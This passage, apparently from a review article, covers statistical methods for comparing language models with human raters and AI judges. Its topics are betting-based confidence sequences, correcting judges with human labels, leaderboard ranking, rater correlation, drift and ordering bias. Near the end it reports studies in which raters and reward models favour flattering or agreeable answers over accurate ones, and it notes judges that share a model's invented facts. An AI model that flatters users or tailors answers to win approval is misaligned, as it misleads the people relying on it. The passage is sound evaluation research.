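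In their betting method, when the candidate average is *m* and the least likely question has selection probability *h*, the largest safe stake on a higher average is

$$\frac{1}{m+1/(Nh)}.$$

At *m* = 0.5, uniform sampling allows a stake of up to 0.67. If one question is only a tenth as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling, the limit falls to 0.095 for every question. In one simulation with betting, a rule designed to pick the most informative questions did much worse than uniform sampling, even though it used the true probability of a correct answer to each question.

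In the paper's other simulations, no selection rule was best in every case, and betting with uniform sampling was always competitive. All of this data was synthetic. The approach also needs a fixed set of questions with past results. For human feedback, that would mean reusing prompts on which raters have already compared earlier models.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) works out how often humans should label the items that an AI judge scores with high confidence. Its method, SOLD, decides whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a chosen tolerance. An item counts as 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise.

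Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right and splits the remaining 1% evenly. Its prediction is 0.985, but the true outcome could be almost 2 lower. Neyman allocation, the standard rule for minimizing variance, would label this item about a sixth as often as one where the judge gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one right. SOLD instead sets a minimum labelling rate for every item, proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

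The difference between Neyman allocation and SOLD grows as judges improve. In the hardest simulated case, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate. SOLD needed only 518 with the more accurate judge.

Zhou and colleagues also tested SOLD on answers from five question-answering systems. Human annotators had marked each answer right or wrong. The judge, which combined two language models and could see reference answers, agreed with the annotators 95% of the time. On average, uniform sampling without the judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD. None of the 19,200 runs across all methods led to a wrong decision.

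Developers may get most of the benefit without a clever rule for choosing which items to label. On a set of multiple-choice questions with a stronger judge, uniform sampling without the judge's predictions needed 5.41 times as many labels as SOLD. With the predictions, it needed only 1.36 times as many. A developer can therefore start by labelling a random sample and applying the simple correction, which also avoids the risk of a badly designed selection rule.

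### Ranking models with a judge's help

Leaderboard votes are spread over many pairs of models, so extra information is especially valuable. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) used a few human votes and many AI verdicts to give each model a range of possible ranks. They tested this on 12 models with votes from Chatbot Arena, using rankings based on 6,336 human votes as a reference.

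With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most frequent rank differed from the reference for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding 990 human votes reduced this to 3. The rankings from GPT-4 alone had narrower uncertainty ranges despite being less accurate, so range width was a poor guide to which rankings to trust. Chatzi and colleagues found that using GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus as a judge improved on human votes alone, but they did not find this for GPT-3.5.

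Their guarantee applies to large samples of a size fixed in advance, with comparisons drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover platforms that use past votes to choose the next pair. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to such platforms with the same inverse weights as Chatbot Arena. The method, PP-Rank, also gives the judge's predictions less weight when they are inaccurate.

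A test of PP-Rank simulated 10,000 votes on ten models, using a reward model in place of human voters and a policy that concentrated votes on the current leaders. For at least one pair of models, nominal 90% intervals based only on AI judges never contained the true difference. The same was true of intervals from the standard prediction-powered method, which ignores the adaptive choice of pairs. PP-Rank's intervals contained the true difference at least 88% of the time for every pair.

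In a separate test, the platform used adaptive sampling to find the best model. PP-Rank identified it with the required confidence in 74% of runs, compared with 52% using the votes alone.

Sargent and colleagues also prove that an imperfect judge cannot fully replace human labels for a comparison. If the chance of showing a pair to people shrinks towards zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate can no longer improve at the usual rate.

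PP-Rank still requires a stopping date fixed in advance, whereas SERPANT allows stopping at any time but uses only human votes. An analyst could in principle combine them by betting on corrected values for every pair, using SERPANT's threshold. This would require every model to answer every prompt in the pool and the judge to score every pair of answers.

### When the judge shares the model's faults

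An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. Suppose B invents convincing facts on 10% of prompts, and a judge trained on similar data prefers those answers while raters reject them. The judge's average then overstates B's win rate by 10 points, even if the judge agrees with raters on every other prompt. Gao, Hu and colleagues note that different language models often make highly correlated errors, so adding more judges may not help.

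Random human labels protect the estimate from a shared fault. About 10% of the labelled prompts will show the fault, and the correction will subtract its effect, but the interval will be wider or people will have to label more prompts. CELEUS is an extreme case, because its surrogate scores in the main tests came from the evaluated model itself. If that model is confidently wrong and the smaller model agrees with it, the item gets a low priority. But the floor ensures that people still see some of these items, and each one they see gets more weight in the estimate.

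| Design | Source of the predictions | Is the estimate protected from shared faults? |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | Judge | No |
| *Trust or Escalate* | Judge, when it is confident | Only as far as new items resemble the labelled ones |
| *CELEUS* | Evaluated model and a smaller one | Yes, at any stopping time |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Earlier models' results | Yes, at any stopping time |
| Zhou and colleagues | Judge | Yes, at any stopping time |
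| Gao, Hu and colleagues | Several judges | Yes, at any stopping time |
| Chatzi and colleagues | Judge | Yes, in large samples of a planned size |
| Sargent and colleagues | Judge | Yes, in large samples of a planned size |

*Trust or Escalate* uses a small calibration set labelled by people to set a confidence threshold above which an AI judge should agree with the human majority at a chosen rate. Items below the threshold go to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the method gives no verdict. On a set of chatbot comparisons, it gave verdicts on 79% of the items, mostly using cheaper models, and over 80% of those verdicts agreed with the human majority.

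But even with 80% agreement, the judge's win rate can be wrong. If every disagreement favours B, the judge overstates B's win rate on those items by 20 points. The items without a verdict may also differ from the rest. If a new model has a fault that was absent from the calibration set, there will be no later human labels to reveal it.

Shared faults also limit how much AI judges can reduce human labelling for the models that matter most. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Florian Dorner and colleagues that correcting a judge with random human labels reduces the number of labels needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. A developer testing a new leading model may not have a judge more accurate than that model.

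An AI judge can also change during labelling. Bets remain fair if each prediction is fixed before its human label arrives. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses human labels to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system being evaluated.

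## Which facts about raters and data can break the guarantee?

Anytime-valid methods work only if each bet is fair given the judgments so far. The bets can become unfair when one rater gives many answers, when raters or models change, or when some answers arrive sooner than others. Even a valid guarantee covers only what the raters reward, which may not be what the developer wants to measure.

### Several answers from one rater

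Suppose 50 raters judge 20 pairs each, for a total of 1,000 judgments. A rater who likes brief answers will keep voting for the briefer model, so that rater's twentieth vote adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in votes that comes from differences between raters. If each rater gives *m* votes, the variance of the observed win rate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

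$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 1,000 judgments give only as much information as about 513 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the width of an interval grows with the square root of the design effect. The correct interval is therefore about 40% wider than one that assumes the judgments are independent.

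| Votes per rater | Design effect if ρ = 0.05 | Independent votes that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 833 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 513 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 290 |

Votes from the same 50 people can never carry more information than 50/0.05 = 1,000 independent votes, however many each person gives.

The value of 0.05 is only an example, and a developer should estimate ρ from a pilot. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a design effect of 3.4 for ρ = 0.1 and 25 answers per group. It also notes that the formula approximates a variance, so an exact test that uses the reduced sample size gives only a rough answer.

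The formula assumes that everyone gives the same number of votes, which is rarely true on public platforms. Users of a site for comparing generated 3D objects gave a median of 8 votes and a mean of 15.2, according to *3D Arena* (2025). In a set of about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). When the numbers differ, *m* should be an average that counts each rater once for every vote they cast. In the Chatbot Arena data, the ordinary average is about 3 votes per voter, but this weighted average is at least 14. Those votes cover many pairs of models, so the problem is smaller for any single pair. Chatbot Arena also limits the number of votes from one internet address, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

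Lee points out that dependence between judgments makes real differences harder to detect. An analyst who ignores it will also get more false positives. With a design effect of 1.95, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of about 16%, even with a single planned look.

Betting does not solve the problem of correlated votes from the same rater. Suppose two models are tied overall, but half the raters prefer B 61% of the time and the other half 39% of the time. The correlation ρ between votes from the same rater is then about 0.05. After a few votes from one rater, the next is no longer an even bet, because the earlier votes are evidence of which group the rater belongs to. A gambler who always stakes 20% of their capital on B would have constant expected capital if the votes were independent. Here it grows by about 40% with every rater who gives 20 votes, and the chance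 of ever reaching 20 times the starting capital rises from just under 5% to roughly 18%.

The solution is to monitor by rater. The analyst waits until a rater has finished, calculates the share *X* of that rater's votes that went to B, and multiplies the capital by

$$1+\lambda\left(X-\tfrac12\right),$$

with λ between −2 and 2. This is fair if the models are tied on average across raters and the raters are an independent random sample, however closely one rater's votes resemble each other. Each rater should get new prompts, because shared prompts would connect the raters. The number of votes per rater should be fixed beforehand, so that it can't depend on the answers.

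This bet is exact but uses votes inefficiently. At a win rate of 0.60 and λ = 1.8, it takes about 22 raters, or 440 votes, to reach 20. Betting on independent votes with the best constant stake would take about 150 votes.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) instead estimates from the data how much raters differ. The method updates only after a rater finishes, and it allows any pattern of dependence within a rater's answers. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of raters grows, so Lindon advises against starting to monitor after only a few. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* uses the same method with survey respondents as the independent units.

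### When raters, prompts or models change

Suppose B's win rate is 0.60 for the first 1,000 votes and 0.50 for the next 1,000, perhaps because different people have started voting. After 2,000 votes, the average of the win rates at the time of each vote is 0.55. Some confidence sequences are valid for this average even as it changes. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) constructs an approximate one. It requires, among other conditions, that the votes stay unpredictable enough for their total variance to keep growing. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) provides exact versions for bounded scores.

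In the example, an interval from 0.52 to 0.58 would be correct for the average so far, even though it excludes the current win rate of 0.50. The average is the right measure if the developer wants to know which model people preferred during the test. It is also suitable when preferences follow a regular cycle, such as weekdays and weekends, if the test covers whole cycles. It doesn't show which model people will prefer next month.

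Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference Under Outcome Delay*, argue that when conditions are changing, continuous monitoring is for reporting honestly what is known so far. They don't recommend using it to stop early and declare a winner, because that would require strong assumptions about future changes.

If the tested model changes during the study, the average describes a mixture of versions that no user will get. The developer should test a fixed version and start a new study after each update. For this reason, Chen and colleagues limited their analysis to dated versions and models with published weights.

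The researchers found that people's standards had changed even though the models had not. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In the 14 pairs with many votes both early and late, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. Harder prompts could explain part of the rise, since the public data contain no prompt texts, but the rise hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, topic and difficulty.

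Choices between two answers were much more stable. Among votes that chose one of the two answers, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen in the early months of the data. A developer who compares A's approval in May with B's in August could see a drop of about 5 points even if the models were equally good. Showing both models' answers to the same raters in the same period avoids most of this error.

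If the developer needs an absolute score, raters can keep judging a fixed set of old answers alongside the new ones. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by using other models' votes to estimate the monthly change, then subtracting it. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Votes cast in the same week were also correlated. Accounting for this raised the standard error of the monthly trend from 0.07 to 0.18, equivalent to a design effect of about 6 or 7. Monitoring by rater does not correct for influences that all raters share, so spreading collection over several weeks is safer than buying every vote in one.

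### Has the system changed, or the judge?

AI judges change too, often without notice, when a provider updates them. *Who Drifted*, a paper from June 2026, uses human labels to detect such changes in a system that monitors a product's quality with an AI judge. People label 200 answers once, and the judge rescores one of them for every five new answers from the product. A product change cannot affect these old answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

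One e-process monitors this gap and another monitors the product's scores. If both raise an alarm, the method attributes the alarms to the judge, unless the product's alarm came earlier by more than an allowed delay, called the guard window.

The researchers tested two real changes, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. After the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test because the product monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

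A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. With a guard window of 300 answers, the method was right in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and all 120 streams of summaries. When nothing changed, it raised a false alarm about the judge in 3% of streams, while a repeated z-test did so in 75% of the streams of assistant answers.

The check needs enough labelled answers. With 50 of them, rescored a quarter as often, the method detected the change to the lenient judge only 7% of the time. The check also assumes that the human labels are still right. If people's standards rise as they did on Chatbot Arena, an unchanged judge will keep agreeing with labels that raters would no longer give. People should therefore relabel the set from time to time.

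### Arrival order and missing answers

The order in which a developer schedules prompts can also make the win rate change over time. Suppose B wins 65% of comparisons on easy prompts and 42% on the rest, and 30% of users' prompts are easy. B's overall win rate is then 48.9%, slightly worse than A's. If raters get 300 easy prompts first, an analyst who stakes 20% on B will typically reach a capital of 20 after about 75 votes. More than 99% of such studies will wrongly declare B better, compared with at most 5% if the prompts come in random order.

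The order of raters also has to be random, because the first people to accept a task may differ from those who accept it later. Random order doesn't correct for the absence of people who never take part. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that users of a French government platform for comparing models tend to be interested in AI already, and may write short prompts to test the models instead of doing real work. A confidence sequence based on data from such a site applies only to the kind of people who visit it. To learn about other users, the developer must recruit them, or give more weight to under-represented groups and assume that the members who did take part are typical.

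Even if the developer assigns prompts at random, the answers may not arrive in random order. Suppose two models are tied, and 500 raters start at the same moment. Those who prefer B take two minutes on average, while those who prefer A take four because they check more facts. If the times follow an exponential distribution, about 158 votes for B and 98 for A will have arrived after two minutes. B appears to win 62% of the comparisons, and the capital of the uniform mixture is about 90, far above the threshold of 20. Once everyone has answered, the split is about 250 to 250.

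The analyst can prevent this by processing votes in the order raters received the tasks. If vote 37 is late, the analyst holds votes 38 onwards until it arrives. With batches, the analyst can wait until the whole batch is complete.

Some votes never arrive. If B wins 504 of 900 votes (56%) and another 100 are missing, B's share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 50.4% to 60.4%. To show that B is better, a cautious analyst can count every missing vote as a vote for A. If the capital still reaches 20, the missing votes could not have changed the conclusion.

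Delays are harder to handle when each user tries only one model and gives feedback later. Lindon and Kallus study such experiments, including advertising tests in which one version leads people to buy sooner but spend less. Because the version affects which results the analyst has seen at any moment, Lindon and Kallus estimate what the total would have been by that time if everyone had received the same version. They prove that the error in the estimated difference between versions is not a martingale, however one defines the available information. They therefore build a separate confidence sequence for each version, split the error allowance between the two, and combine them.

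### Many measures and unreported restarts

A developer may track ten measures, such as accuracy and tone, in each of four groups of users. If the analyst divides the 5% allowance equally among the 40 tests, as with many pairs of models, each test must reach a capital of 800. At a win rate of 0.60, this takes about 330 votes, compared with 150 for a single test. If a group makes up a quarter of users, the whole study would need about 1,320 votes to get 330 from that group.

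The shares don't have to be equal. The developer could reserve 0.04 for the overall preference and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other measures, as long as it sets the shares before collection starts. Lindon's method can also give simultaneous intervals for several measures from the same raters and for every weighted sum of them, so the developer can choose the weights after seeing the results.

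When some false claims are acceptable, the analyst can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of claims that are false. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* recommends the e-BH procedure, which works regardless of how the measures depend on each other. With 40 measures and a limit of 5%, the analyst may make *k* claims if at least *k* e-values reach 800/*k*. For example, the analyst may make eight claims if eight e-values are at least 100, whereas a single claim requires an e-value of at least 800.

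Restarting a study also uses up the error allowance. Suppose the models are tied and the analyst bets 20% on B, but whenever the capital falls below 0.5, discards the votes and restarts with a capital of 1. Each attempt has only about a 2.6% chance of reaching 20, but an analyst who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually, after roughly 1,300 votes on average. The report would contain only the successful attempt, and readers couldn't tell from its data that there had been others.

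An analyst can restart validly by giving each attempt a smaller share of the allowance than the last, as with successive leaderboard updates. With the shares used there, the first attempt needs a capital of 40, the second 120 and the third 240. Pausing and then continuing with all the old votes is not a restart and requires no such adjustment.

Readers can't apply this correction if the developer doesn't report the number of attempts. With ten independent attempts, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The same problem arises if the developer tries several measures or prompt sets and reports only the best. If the developer registers every study before its first vote, others can count all the attempts, including those that failed.

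### When raters reward the wrong thing

Raters may prefer an answer because it is long, flattering or confident. The win rate will then differ from what the developer wanted to measure, even if all the votes are independent and in random order.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested the same language model with different instructions. After a simulated user had repeatedly argued for wrong answers, a version told to put accuracy before agreement answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions, they rated the more accurate one lower on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

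These raters did not see the factual questions, so the study doesn't show that they preferred false answers. They may have disliked the tone. Two versions told to be agreeable got no better ratings than the ordinary one.

How much raters favour agreeable answers depends on who judges and how. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. Some of this gap is harmless, because users are often right, but it grew to 23.4 points when users made moral claims that the grader considered invalid. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3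 points, so those annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answers.

These results show that a win rate partly depends on which raters are chosen and what instructions they receive. They don't support the sweeping conclusion of *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users.

More votes make this kind of error harder to notice. Suppose careful experts would prefer B 48% of the time, but ordinary raters prefer it 54% of the time because B flatters them. The table shows how often a standard 95% interval from a planned sample of raters' votes would contain the experts' 48%.

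| Votes | Typical interval | Studies whose interval contains 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.64 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.51 to 0.57 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.53 to 0.55 | Almost none |

With about 70 votes, the typical sampling error is as small as the 6-point bias. With more votes, the bias is larger than the sampling error, and a confidence sequence narrows around the wrong number just as quickly as it would around the right one without the bias.

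Reward models can learn such biases and add others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with people and found that the models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did, but favoured agreeable answers to a similar degree. More votes from the same raters might correct the bias towards jargon, but would probably reinforce the one towards agreeable answers.

A developer can reduce the bias by asking raters to check facts before voting, or by asking them separately which answer is more accurate and which is more pleasant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking how often the preferred answer in the data agrees with a claim that needs correction.

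The developer can also measure the bias by giving experts more time and access to sources and having them judge a random sample of the pairs. The developer can then use their judgments to correct the win rate from ordinary raters' votes, just as one can use human labels to correct an AI judge's scores. A developer who only wants to know which model people like better doesn't need this correction, because the ordinary votes already measure that.
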